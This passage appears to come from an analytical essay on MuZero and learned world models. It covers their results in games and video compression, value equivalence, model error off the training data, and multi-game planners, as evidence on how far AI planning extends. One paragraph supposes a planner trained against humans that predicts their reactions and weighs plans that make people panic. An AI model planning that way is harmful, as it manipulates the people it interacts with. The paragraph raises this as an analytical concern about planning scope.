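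MuZero's search can also continue past the end of a game. During training, the engineers treat a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model learns to keep predicting the same result. But if the network overlooks a stalemate, MuZero's search, unlike AlphaZero's, has no simulator to correct the mistake.

The closure argument no longer holds after these changes. For MuZero, the same reasoning proves only that every node after the first is an output of g, and those outputs could in principle represent anything that fits in the array of numbers.

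### What the engineers still supply

DeepMind describes MuZero as mastering games without knowing their rules. This is true of the search, but the engineers still build a lot of information about each game into the rest of the system.

MuZero's designers choose the set of actions and how to encode them. In chess, the encoding gives the square a piece leaves, the square it goes to and what a pawn promotes to. Atari has 18 actions. The game program provides the legal moves in the current position and the reward, which is the result of a board game or the points scored in Atari.

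The input format also reflects knowledge of the games. MuZero receives the last eight positions in Go and shogi, as AlphaZero does, but the last 100 in chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues made this change so that the network could predict draws correctly. A chess player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side, 100 in total, without a capture or a pawn move. The engineers therefore needed to know the rules of chess to choose a suitable input. For Atari, MuZero receives the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them.

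The real game still produces all of MuZero's training data. It carries out each chosen action, returns the next observation and restarts when it ends, so MuZero can keep training no matter how often it loses. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to play games and only 16 to train the network.

DeepMind therefore removed the rules simulator from the search but kept it as the referee, so MuZero still sees nothing except its game.

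### Results in board games and Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with both programs running 800 simulations per move. Its Go network was smaller than AlphaZero's, with 16 blocks of layers instead of 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of g may add to the network's understanding of the position, since the hidden state carries over earlier computation.

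For Atari, they converted each game's score into a percentage, where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score:

(MuZero's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The median across 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system, which doesn't plan with a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. But the median hides how much the results vary:

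| Game | Human score | MuZero's score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 243,401 | 3,659% |
| Breakout | 30 | 864 | 2,999% |
| Pong | 15 | 21 | 118% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 15,300 | 22% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0% |

MuZero scored below the human testers in six games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get through a long series of obstacles before scoring any points. Until MuZero happens to score, a model that always predicts a reward of zero has no errors to learn from. A rules simulator would at least give the search the result of climbing a ladder or touching a skull, even before the player scores.

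### What more planning time adds

MuZero's results in Go suggest that its learned model supports more than shallow planning, and that MuZero is therefore a good test of an objection about planners. DeepMind trained MuZero with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, then gave it up to 10 seconds. With the extra time, MuZero improved about as much as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. *MuZero* (2020), a later account of the work by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, reports a gain of more than 1,000 Elo points between 0.1 and 50 seconds per move.

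Extra search helped much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move. Its average score levelled off at about 100 simulations and then fell slightly, possibly because its model is less accurate in Atari. It also played well with a single simulation, which means picking the action that the policy network prefers.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what the search contributes at different stages. They tested versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Go on a 9 × 9 board. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%, the median results were:

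| How the agent uses search | Score |
|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead in training and doesn't search when choosing actions | 46.7% |
| Uses deeper search only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Uses deeper search only to produce training targets | 68.5% |
| Uses deeper search for both, but not after training | 90.3% |
| Also searches after training (full MuZero) | 100% |

Most of MuZero's benefit from search comes during training. Search after training helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which a jointed arm must swing itself upright. Go is therefore the best evidence that a planner can be very strong with a learned model. MuZero's Atari scores are weaker evidence about planning, because the network alone can achieve much of the same performance.

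### Video compression as a game

MuZero's first large commercial use was in compressing YouTube videos. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) applied it to VP9, a video format widely used on YouTube. The encoder sets how strongly to compress each frame. Lightly compressed frames look better but use more bits, and the whole video must stay within a target size. If the encoder uses too many bits on a quiet opening, it may have too few left for an action scene at the end.

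To use MuZero for video compression, the researchers had to turn compression into a game. Each game encodes one video, and each move sets a frame's compression level to a whole number from 0 to 255. MuZero's input, which replaces the board position, consists of statistics about the video, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, the type of the next frame, and the target size.

Defining a win was harder. Mandhane and colleagues wanted the best video quality within the size limit, but MuZero maximizes a single number. They first tried subtracting a penalty from the quality score when a video went over the limit. No single penalty suited every video and size target, and this version was hard to tune and performed badly.

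They solved the problem by having MuZero compete against its own past results. For each combination of video and target size, the program keeps a running average of the quality and of how far the result exceeded the target. It then scores each new attempt like this:

1. If both the new attempt and the past average are within the target, MuZero wins if the quality is better than its average and loses if it is worse.
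2. Otherwise, it wins if it exceeds the target by less than its average and loses if it exceeds it by more.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second, and past attempts stayed within it on average. A new attempt at 508 wins if its quality is above average, but one at 520 loses whatever its quality. The average that MuZero has to beat rises as it improves.

In addition to MuZero's usual training, Mandhane and colleagues trained the model to predict other measurements of the encoding, and found these predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves.

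MuZero trained on 20,000 short videos, with 200 simulations per decision, and was tested on 3,062 five-second clips. When quality was measured by differences between pixels, it needed 4.72% fewer bits than the encoder's standard method for the same quality, and a version also rewarded for saving bits needed 6.28% fewer. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect what viewers notice, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The standard method exceeded the target size in 64% of cases, compared with 20% and 16% for the two versions of MuZero.

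The tested system didn't search, because encoding has to be fast. It used the compression level that its policy network gave the highest probability, and that network had been trained with search.

DeepMind then applied MuZero to YouTube videos. *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that it reduced bits by an average of 4% across a varied set of videos. Zhernov told Fortune (2022) that YouTube was already using it for most of its videos.

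### Did the method reach more problems?

The prediction about the method's range was largely right. The same algorithm handled board games, video games and a commercial engineering problem, and DeepMind didn't have to write a simulator for the search to use in any of them. Later versions extended that range. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) mentions Sampled MuZero, which can choose from a continuous range of actions, and Stochastic MuZero, which handles chance events.

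But these successes don't show that MuZero can plan where a simulator is impossible. Atari games and video encoders are both computer programs, so engineers could in principle run copies of them inside the search, as Hamrick and colleagues did with Atari games. In IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind's New AI Masters Games Without Even Being Taught the Rules*, MuZero's co-author Thomas Hubert says that AlphaZero couldn't have done the video compression work. His colleague Julian Schrittwieser says this is because it "would be very expensive". An encoder is far slower than a program that moves chess pieces, and the search would have to run it hundreds of times for every frame.

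In these cases, learning the model reduced the computation needed for planning or saved engineers from connecting a complicated program to the search. That still extended the method's range. But a learned model isn't always the better choice when the rules are available. Wu and colleagues compared AlphaZero and MuZero on small-board Go and Othello and concluded that the better choice may depend on the game.

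MuZero also needs a great deal of practice. DeepMind used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is over ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed of 60 frames per second. A robot learning in a real building couldn't practise that much, and it couldn't restart undamaged after every mistake. MuZero removed one obstacle to using AlphaZero's method in the real world, the need to write down the rules, but it still needs a lot of practice in which mistakes do no lasting damage.

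### Did one trained agent do more than its game?

DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each of the three board games and each of the 57 Atari games. The same algorithm therefore produced sixty different players, each trained on only one game. The chess network can't play shogi, for example, so the prediction that the trained agent would become broader was wrong.

MuZero's Atari networks all take inputs in the same format, unlike AlphaZero's networks for different board games, so engineers could run the Breakout network on Ms. Pac-Man. It would play badly, because it was trained only on Breakout. At least within Atari, training on a single game is enough to keep the agent narrow, even without a game-specific input format or a rules simulator in the search.

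Hamrick and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the learned model in trained MuZero agents' search with the real simulator. If searching with a simulator makes an agent narrow, the swap should have made these agents narrower, or at least no broader.

On the original tasks, the real simulator improved scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, with scores that more than doubled at 625 simulations. But the simulator gave the search access to information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

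The researchers then trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, extra search improved the scores very slightly and then made them worse. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes in training. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes.

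Putting the simulator back therefore made the agents slightly more adaptable. An exact simulator works as well in unfamiliar mazes as in familiar ones, but a learned model may not. The policy and value networks held the agents back because they had learned from too few kinds of maze, so the search was poorly guided even with a perfect simulator.

This is strong evidence against the strong version as a claim about the trained agent, though the test covered only small changes within one game. Training one network on many tasks doesn't automatically solve the problem either. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports that a MuZero agent trained on 45 robot-arm tasks succeeded in only 17.7% of attempts at new ones.

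### Did the plans take in more of the world?

David Silver, who led the MuZero team, described its model in sweeping terms when he told the BBC that the system could "build its own understanding of how the world works" (*DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*). His description in *DeepMind unveils new details of game-mastering A.I* (Kahn, 2020) is closer to what the training does. He says there that MuZero makes up an "internal fiction", which is good enough as long as it leads to something that matches reality.

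Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if it predicts rewards and values correctly for given policies, whether or not it predicts anything else. MuZero is trained to learn this kind of model. Its hidden state can leave out a cloud that drifts across the screen without ever affecting the score. A value-equivalent model may well represent less than a rules simulator, which has to compute the whole next position, including pieces that no longer matter.

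Anand and colleagues looked for signs of this in two games from Procgen, a set of Atari-like games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the screen from MuZero's hidden states, without affecting MuZero itself. In a maze game called Chaser, the hidden state for the current moment contained the exact position of the player's character. The hidden state after five imagined steps did not, although the character's position clearly matters for the score.

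As far as anyone has observed, MuZero's plans therefore didn't extend beyond the game when DeepMind removed the simulator. In this experiment, they didn't even include everything important in the game. This evidence is limited, because a network trained to reconstruct game screens could never reveal a plan about anything else. But MuZero's training would not have rewarded such a plan, since no event outside the game affected its score or appeared in its observations.

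The strong version is therefore also wrong about the scope of the plans. But removing the simulator did change what determines that scope, from the rules engineers write for AlphaZero to what MuZero's model can observe and what helps it predict reward, value and policy.

The difference would matter if people were part of the environment. An AlphaGo trained against simulated humans might learn to value positions that make people resign, but MuZero could also predict people's reactions inside its search. Engineers would have to train it against humans and treat the human's reply as part of what follows each move, like the ghosts' movements in Ms. Pac-Man. The dynamics function would then learn to predict those replies to the extent that they affected the result. The search could use these predictions to compare plans that make people panic with plans that don't. The main practical obstacle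 would be finding people to play enough games.

Engineers also have reasons to train the model to predict more than reward, value and policy. When Anand and colleagues trained MuZero to reconstruct the screen as well, its average score on new Procgen levels rose from 0.50 to 0.57, where 1 is the highest possible score. Two other methods of adding predictions raised it to 0.63 and 0.64. The video compression system needed extra predictions too. These additions still covered only the game or the video, but they show that a model limited to what matters for reward can be too narrow to do its own task well.

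## How far can a learned simulator be trusted beyond its training data?

A rules simulator for chess is as accurate in a position that nobody has ever reached as it is in the opening position. On a board with fifteen white knights, it still computes every legal move correctly, because the rule for moving a knight doesn't depend on how many there are. A learned model isn't guaranteed to be accurate in new positions, and its predictions become less reliable as positions and plans get further from the games in its training data.

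A learned model might leave out parts of the world that didn't matter for its training task, and it might be wrong about situations that rarely came up in training. Replacing hand-coded rules with such a model could therefore make a planner narrower, which is the opposite of what would follow from the strong version of the simulator objection.

### What a value-equivalent model has to get right

Engineers usually train a model to predict the next state of the world as accurately as possible. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argued that this wastes a network's limited capacity, because a planner only needs predictions that help it compare plans.

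Their definition of *value equivalence* uses the Bellman operator, a standard tool for working out how good a policy is. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and v is any function that gives each state a number. The operator takes the reward for the next action and adds the number for the state that follows, reduced by a discount γ:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Applying the operator repeatedly to any v converges to the true value of following π.

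A learned model predicts its own rewards and next states, so it has its own version of the operator, T̃_π. The model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The model can get the next state wrong and still satisfy this definition, as long as it predicts the reward and the average of v correctly. Each policy or function added to the two sets rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues proved that if the sets contain all possible policies and functions, only a perfect model of the environment satisfies the definition.

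A value-equivalent model therefore only has to cover the policies and functions used in its training. MuZero's training uses many of both, which Grimm and colleagues suggest may explain why it outperforms similar systems. But all of these policies and functions concern the score and the choice of moves in a single game.

There is a good reason to accept this narrowness. Grimm and colleagues found that, on small tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small.

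### A corridor with a lamp

Suppose a robot can move left or right along a corridor of four squares. Reaching square 4, the exit, gives 1 point and ends the episode. A lamp turns on when the robot steps onto square 1 and then stays on. The lamp doesn't affect the reward.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that always goes right has a value of 0.81 on square 1, 0.9 on square 2 and 1 on square 3, whether or not the lamp is on. A model that contains only the four squares, without the lamp, gives exactly these values. It also gives correct values for every other policy that chooses moves by position alone, and the best policy is one of these. It would give wrong values for a policy such as "go right only if the lamp is on", but the planner can find the best policy without evaluating that one.

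Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, proved a general version of this. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives each policy in a set its correct long-run value. If those values never depend on some feature of the world, such as the background of an image, the model can predict anything about that feature and still meet the definition. They also proved that if a model gives every possible policy its correct value, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on a model's error by this standard.

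Now suppose the exit gives a reward only if the lamp is on. A robot on square 2 with the lamp off should go left to turn it on and then go right three times. The reward comes on the fourth move, so this plan is worth 0.9³ = 0.729.

The model that leaves out the lamp can't find this plan. If engineers retrain its reward prediction on episodes in which the lamp was on half the time when the robot reached the exit, the model will learn to predict an average reward of 0.5 there.

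| Plan from square 2, lamp off | Real value, old task | Real value, new task | Model's prediction, new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Left, right, right, right | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.36 |

The planner chooses the short route and gets no point. A longer search doesn't help, because no state in its tree records whether the lamp is on. With a rules simulator, engineers would only have to change the line of code that awards the point. The simulator already tracked whether the lamp was on, so the search would find the detour immediately.

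Engineers could fix the learned model by retraining all of it on the new task, since the lamp now helps to predict the reward. They could also have set a stricter requirement from the start by adding to V a function that equals 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. For a move left from square 2 with the lamp off, the true operator then gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A model in which the lamp never changes gives 0, so it is no longer value-equivalent.

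Grimm and colleagues also calculated how quickly such requirements narrow the choice of models. The corridor has eight states (four squares, with the lamp on or off) and two actions. If the rewards are known, and the requirements cover both actions and k independent functions, the set of equivalent models has at most 8 × (16 − 2k) dimensions. That limit is 64 for four independent functions that depend only on position, and it falls to zero for eight independent functions, when only the true model satisfies the definition.

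*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also concludes that a small model can be enough for a restricted set of policies and values, even if it could not generate realistic experience of the environment.

### How accurate is MuZero's model?

Unlike the model without a lamp, MuZero's models are imperfect even at their original task. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared each agent's learned model with the real game.

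They measured the error as the difference between the total discounted reward that a sequence of actions earned in the game and the total that the model predicted. They tested sequences of up to 10 actions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same numbers of steps that the models were trained to predict.

For the agent's own behaviour, the errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with sequence length. So MuZero's model isn't fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

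He and colleagues then tested the model on behaviour that the agent would rarely choose. In Cart Pole, where the agent can only push the cart left or right, there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight actions. They ranked all of these by how likely the agent was to choose them, and did the same for sequences of four actions in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to strengthen with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

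They also saved copies of each agent during training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate when evaluating the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the agent's later policies. This is a serious problem for planning, which is meant to improve on the agent's current policy. If the model doesn't assign a higher value to a better policy, searching deeper won't find it. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

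### Why the search needs the policy prior

MuZero's search spends most of its simulations on moves that the policy network gives a high prior probability. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the learned model, so the results would depend mainly on the model. For comparison, they ran the same searches with the real game as the simulator.

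In Cart Pole, search without the prior worked somewhat with the learned model, but far less well than with the real game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model. Removing the prior generally did more harm with the learned model than with the real game, but Breakout was the exception, so the failure there is harder to attribute to the learned model.

Search tends to make the effects of model error worse. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a familiar plan is worth 0.6. It also evaluates twenty unfamiliar plans, each worth 0.2, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently of the others. The chance that it overrates at least one of them is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or more than 99.999%. A search that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost certainly choose a plan worth 0.2 that the model rates at 0.7. Searching more unfamiliar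 plans makes this even more likely.

The policy prior protects MuZero from this because the search rarely tries actions with a low prior, and so rarely overrates them. The policy network learned to imitate the agent's own choices, which also produced the model's training data, so the model has usually been trained on many examples of actions with a high prior. When He and colleagues tested this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the model made smaller errors on the sequences that the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

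AlphaZero's search uses the same kind of prior, mainly to save time. More simulations can eventually make up for a bad prior, because the simulator returns the true consequences of each move. With MuZero's learned model, the gap between guided and unguided search didn't close quickly as the number of simulations grew. The prior therefore keeps MuZero close to its usual behaviour, and the search would often do worse if it strayed further.

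### An exact simulator doesn't solve the whole problem

The learned model and at least one other part of MuZero are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries all the actions at one level before it looks further ahead. Performance collapsed, even when they used the real game as the simulator.

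In Sokoban, the player has five possible actions, so after five simulations a breadth-first search has tried each of them once, and it picks the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the policy network. The simulator was exact, so the value network was the only learned part of the search. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that its estimates are probably least reliable for actions the agent rarely takes.

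AlphaZero also relies on a learned component, its value network. A rules simulator can return the correct position after a strange move, but the network may still misjudge that position. Unless the search reaches the end of the game, it depends on the network's estimate.

Hamrick and colleagues also questioned how much MuZero needs to look ahead. When they limited the search during training to two steps, agents still learned reasonably good policies in Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. In their tests on new mazes, even the real simulator helped only a little. This raises the question of whether an agent needs a model at all if its policy and value networks work in a new setting.

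He and colleagues went further and speculated that MuZero's model may be useful mainly by helping the network represent values and policies, and less by letting the search find better plans. This doesn't fit well with Go, where a longer search makes MuZero much stronger. He and colleagues studied three fully observable games without randomness, and caution that their conclusions don't apply directly to models trained to predict more than MuZero's. Hamrick and colleagues also tested mostly predictable environments and trained each agent on only one task.

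### Why errors do less harm in Go than in Atari

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) investigated why MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model. They trained small versions of MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. They also trained a *decoder*, a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into boards or screens, to see what the model was predicting.

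MuZero's predictions generally got worse the further ahead they went. In the board games, they followed the real game fairly well even when the model predicted a whole game from its first position. In the Atari games, they stayed close for about five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero is trained to predict. Small moving objects, such as the ball in Breakout, often became blurry or disappeared in the predictions.

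Guei and colleagues also found that the models were less accurate on unfamiliar positions. When they gave the fully trained networks positions from the beginning of training, when the agents still played badly, the decoded boards contained blurry stones in the wrong places. In a Gomoku search tree, the boards became blurry after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. Some of this blur may come from the decoder, which was also trained on few such positions.

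The search can offset some of these errors by averaging the values of many positions. In Go, the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. Averaging made no significant difference in Pong, where the errors tended to go in the same direction.

This helps explain why a longer search helps in some games and hurts in others. MuZero kept improving with more simulations in Go and Gomoku, but it got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man once the search reached thousands of simulations. Hamrick and colleagues had found a similar limit in their simplified version of Pac-Man. On unfamiliar mazes, scores began to fall after 125 simulations when the search used the learned model, but only at 3,125 when it used the real game.

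More training on the same task may not remove all the errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that the family of training losses that includes MuZero's is *uncalibrated* as normally used, which means that minimizing these losses doesn't always produce the correct model and value function. They propose corrections, so the problem comes from a particular way of training models and may not apply to learned models in general.

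### New levels are easier than new tasks

Anand and colleagues distinguish two ways of going beyond the training data, which are new levels of a familiar game and new tasks in a familiar world. A new level keeps the basic rules and goal but changes the layout, as in a longer version of the corridor. A new task changes what is rewarded, as when reaching the exit earns a reward only if the lamp is on.

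To test agents on new levels, the researchers used the 16 Procgen games. Each agent trained on 500 levels of a game and then played levels it had never seen. MuZero scored 0.50, well above the 0.36 of a similar agent that had no model and learned the value of each action directly. When they trained this second agent to learn a model as well, but didn't have it plan, its score rose to 0.45.

A learned model can therefore help an agent generalize somewhat more broadly, though most of the gain in this test came before the agent used the model to plan. The variety of the training levels also mattered. Training MuZero to make extra predictions about its observations barely helped with only 10 training levels, but helped a lot with 100 or more.

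For new tasks, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a collection of jobs for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on others, first without any practice and then after 10 million further steps of training on the new tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
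| No model, 10 tasks | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| MuZero, 10 tasks | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| MuZero predicting images too, 10 tasks | 97.8% | 25.0% | 97.5% |
| No model, 45 tasks | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |
| MuZero, 45 tasks | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| MuZero predicting images too, 45 tasks | 74.9% | 18.5% | 81.7% |

Without practice on the new tasks, MuZero did better than the agent without a model, but it still failed most of the time. Predicting images, which had helped on new Procgen levels, made almost no difference here. After practice, both agents succeeded in most attempts, and the agent without a model was slightly ahead when both had trained on 45 tasks. Both agents learned the new tasks faster when they had trained on other tasks than when they started from scratch, so the learned model can't fully explain the speedup.

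Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons why MuZero's earlier training didn't help more with new tasks. Its data came from attempts at the training tasks, so it covered little else that the arm could do. The model may also have learned mainly the features that mattered for the old rewards, which is the problem with the lamp. Some of the difficulty may have come instead from having to discover the new reward, since even a perfect model of the arm's movements doesn't show whether the agent should open a drawer or close it.

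### Training the model without rewards

If a model is narrow because its training covers only one reward, engineers can try training it without rewards. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called planning with a latent dynamics model (PLDM), which trains on records of what an agent saw and did, without scores or goals.

Like MuZero, PLDM has one network that turns an observation into a list of numbers and another that predicts how an action will change the list. But its training compares the predicted list with the list for the agent's actual next observation. Extra terms in the loss prevent the networks from making these match by giving every observation the same list.

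Engineers supply the goal only when the agent has to act. PLDM then searches for a sequence of actions that brings the predicted lists as close as possible to the list for the goal. To give it another task, engineers change the formula it minimizes, without changing the networks. For example, Sobal and colleagues reversed the formula's sign so that the agent had to avoid a place instead of reaching it.

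One study compared PLDM with five methods that learn policies without planning, using 23 datasets from two simple navigation environments in which the agent is a moving dot. PLDM was the only method that could find its way through maze layouts that weren't in its training data, and the only one that performed competitively in every test.

This is the best evidence here that a learned model can make an agent broader, but PLDM depended heavily on its data. In one test, the dot had to go through a door from one room to another. With good training data, PLDM succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, the lowest rate of the six methods. Without any records of the dot going through the door, its success rate fell to 34.4%. HILP, a method without planning, succeeded every time in both cases, so the missing records didn't make the task impossible.

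The prediction that learned simulators bring breadth is therefore partly right, but learning the simulator isn't enough. MuZero learned its simulator and stayed narrow because it trained on one game and its model only had to predict what mattered for playing it. PLDM could take on a new goal without retraining because its model had learned about movement in general, but its new goals and layouts were all in the same simple environment as its training data.

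Model error confines a planner differently from a rules simulator. By the closure argument, AlphaZero cannot plan beyond its game however long it trains. A learned model's errors usually make unfamiliar plans fail, but the search can still explore them, and engineers can reduce the errors by collecting more varied data. A planner that stays narrow only because its model is wrong about everything else may therefore become broader as the model improves.

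## Does planning broaden when one model is learned from many domains?

MuZero trained on only one game and planned only within it, so we can't tell from MuZero what a learned model would do with more varied experience. If MuZero's limits came from its training data, a network trained on many games should be able to plan in all of them.

A system can plan in more games without making broader plans, because each plan may still cover only the current task. Most research on training with many domains has tested how many tasks one system can handle.

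### One network for four board games

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer, the multi-action-value model (MAV), on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. MAV has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but all its training text describes games, so it can't hold a conversation.

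Each input starts with commands that name the game and specify what MAV should write. MAV can write out the position that follows a move, list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, and give the result if the game is over. AlphaZero's search gets the positions, legal moves and results from a rules simulator, and the evaluations from its network.

Schultz and colleagues then used MAV in a Monte Carlo tree search. When the search tries a new move, MAV writes the resulting position as text, which the search stores as a new node. A small program checks the text's format and, if it can't parse the text, gives the node a value of −∞ so that the search avoids it. The program can't detect a correctly formatted position that breaks the rules of the game.

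MAV rarely made such mistakes in chess. On positions from chess puzzles, 99.9% of the moves it recommended were legal, and it almost always updated the board correctly. On randomly generated boards that would never occur in a normal game, 99.6% of its recommended moves were legal and 99.6% of its board updates were correct. Rare errors can still add up over a long plan. If every move on these random boards had an independent 0.4% chance of an error, about 4% of ten-move plans would contain at least one.

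The table shows Elo ratings from tournaments between the programs. A simple tree search that uses random play has a rating of 0 in each game, and ratings for different games aren't comparable.

| Program | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAV, no search | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| MAV, 100 simulations | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| MAV, 500 simulations | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
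| MAV, 1,000 simulations | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | Not tested |
| Stockfish, strongest setting tested | 1,990 | 2,053 | Not tested | Not tested |

Search helped in all four games, though slightly less in Connect Four and Hex than the table suggests. In those two games, the version without search used a cruder way of reading MAV's estimates, which scored about 50 points lower in chess. In Hex, the researchers had to use an ordinary game program to compute the positions because they hadn't trained MAV enough to do it. So the learned simulator worked in three games, two of them forms of chess.

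There is some evidence that MAV's breadth came from its training data. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer was rated 1,370 in chess, almost the same as MAV without search. But in Chess960 it was rated 1,208, compared with 1,278 for MAV. With a 70-point advantage, MAV should score about 60% against it. Schultz and colleagues suggest that MAV may be better there because it trained on Chess960 games, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

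MAV learned its evaluations from strong existing programs, such as Stockfish for chess. Engineers can't use this method in domains that have no such program. The tournaments also covered only the four games in MAV's training data, so they don't show whether it could learn a fifth.

### A search that the network writes out itself

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version of MAV to search within the text it generates. They converted search trees into text and trained the network for 20,000 more steps, taking 40% of the examples from these trees. In a single response, the network lists promising moves, writes out the positions they lead to, evaluates the replies and then names its final choice.

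In one position, the network first rated moving its queen to d6 highest. After writing out the three most promising lines one step further, it found that capturing on g6 with the queen was the only winning move. It played better when it could write out larger trees. In a test on 5,980 positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

This version plays chess without a rules simulator or a search program, so the closure argument can't explain why its planning is narrow. Its plans still consist of chess moves because the training text was about games.

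### One network for 26 Atari games

Other researchers have extended MuZero to many games without giving it evaluations from expert programs. The system in *UniZero* (2024) still searches over hidden states, but predicts them with a transformer that looks at a longer history. Separate encoders can turn images, text or measurements into hidden states, and all tasks share the transformer. According to the paper, a single UniZero model performed about as well on 26 Atari games as networks each trained on one game.

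Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, found that sharing a network was harder than this suggests. They trained UniZero on eight Atari games at once. It quickly learned Pong, but in harder games such as Seaquest, its scores rose at first and then collapsed. Many of the transformer's neurons also became almost inactive, leaving the network less able to learn.

One of the causes they identified is *gradient conflict*. A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's loss. Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) for Pong and (−1, 1) for Seaquest. Training adds them to get (3, 2) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. We can find the approximate effect on each game by multiplying its gradient by this total:

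- Pong: 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, so its loss falls by 14 units.
- Seaquest: −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1, so its loss rises by 1 unit.

The step makes the network much better at Pong and slightly worse at Seaquest. If this happens often enough, easy games can crowd out what the network has learned about harder ones. Adding a label identifying the current game hardly helped with the harder games.

Pu and colleagues got better results by replacing parts of the transformer with a *mixture of experts*, a group of smaller networks with a learned router that chooses a few of them for each input. Different games can then use and change different parameters. The resulting system, ScaleZero, did about as well as separate UniZero networks. Atari scores are percentages of human performance, and the simulated robot control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

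| Tasks | Separate UniZero networks | One ScaleZero network |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean | 38% | 39% |
| 26 Atari games, median | 21% | 16% |
| 18 control tasks, mean | 787 | 770 |
| 18 control tasks, median | 875 | 887 |

A single UniZero network averaged 31% on the Atari games, clearly below the separate networks, contrary to the earlier claim that it matched them. All these scores are far below MuZero's because the benchmark allows very little practice on each game. Pu and colleagues also tested ScaleZero on four text adventures, where it matched the separate networks in three and scored slightly lower in the fourth.

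One network can therefore learn to plan in dozens of different tasks, so a planner of this kind need not stay within one game. But the main effect of training ScaleZero on more games was that it could play more games. Pu and colleagues interpret its higher Atari average as a sign that learning some games helped it with others, but this evidence is weak because the average was only one percentage point higher and the median was lower.

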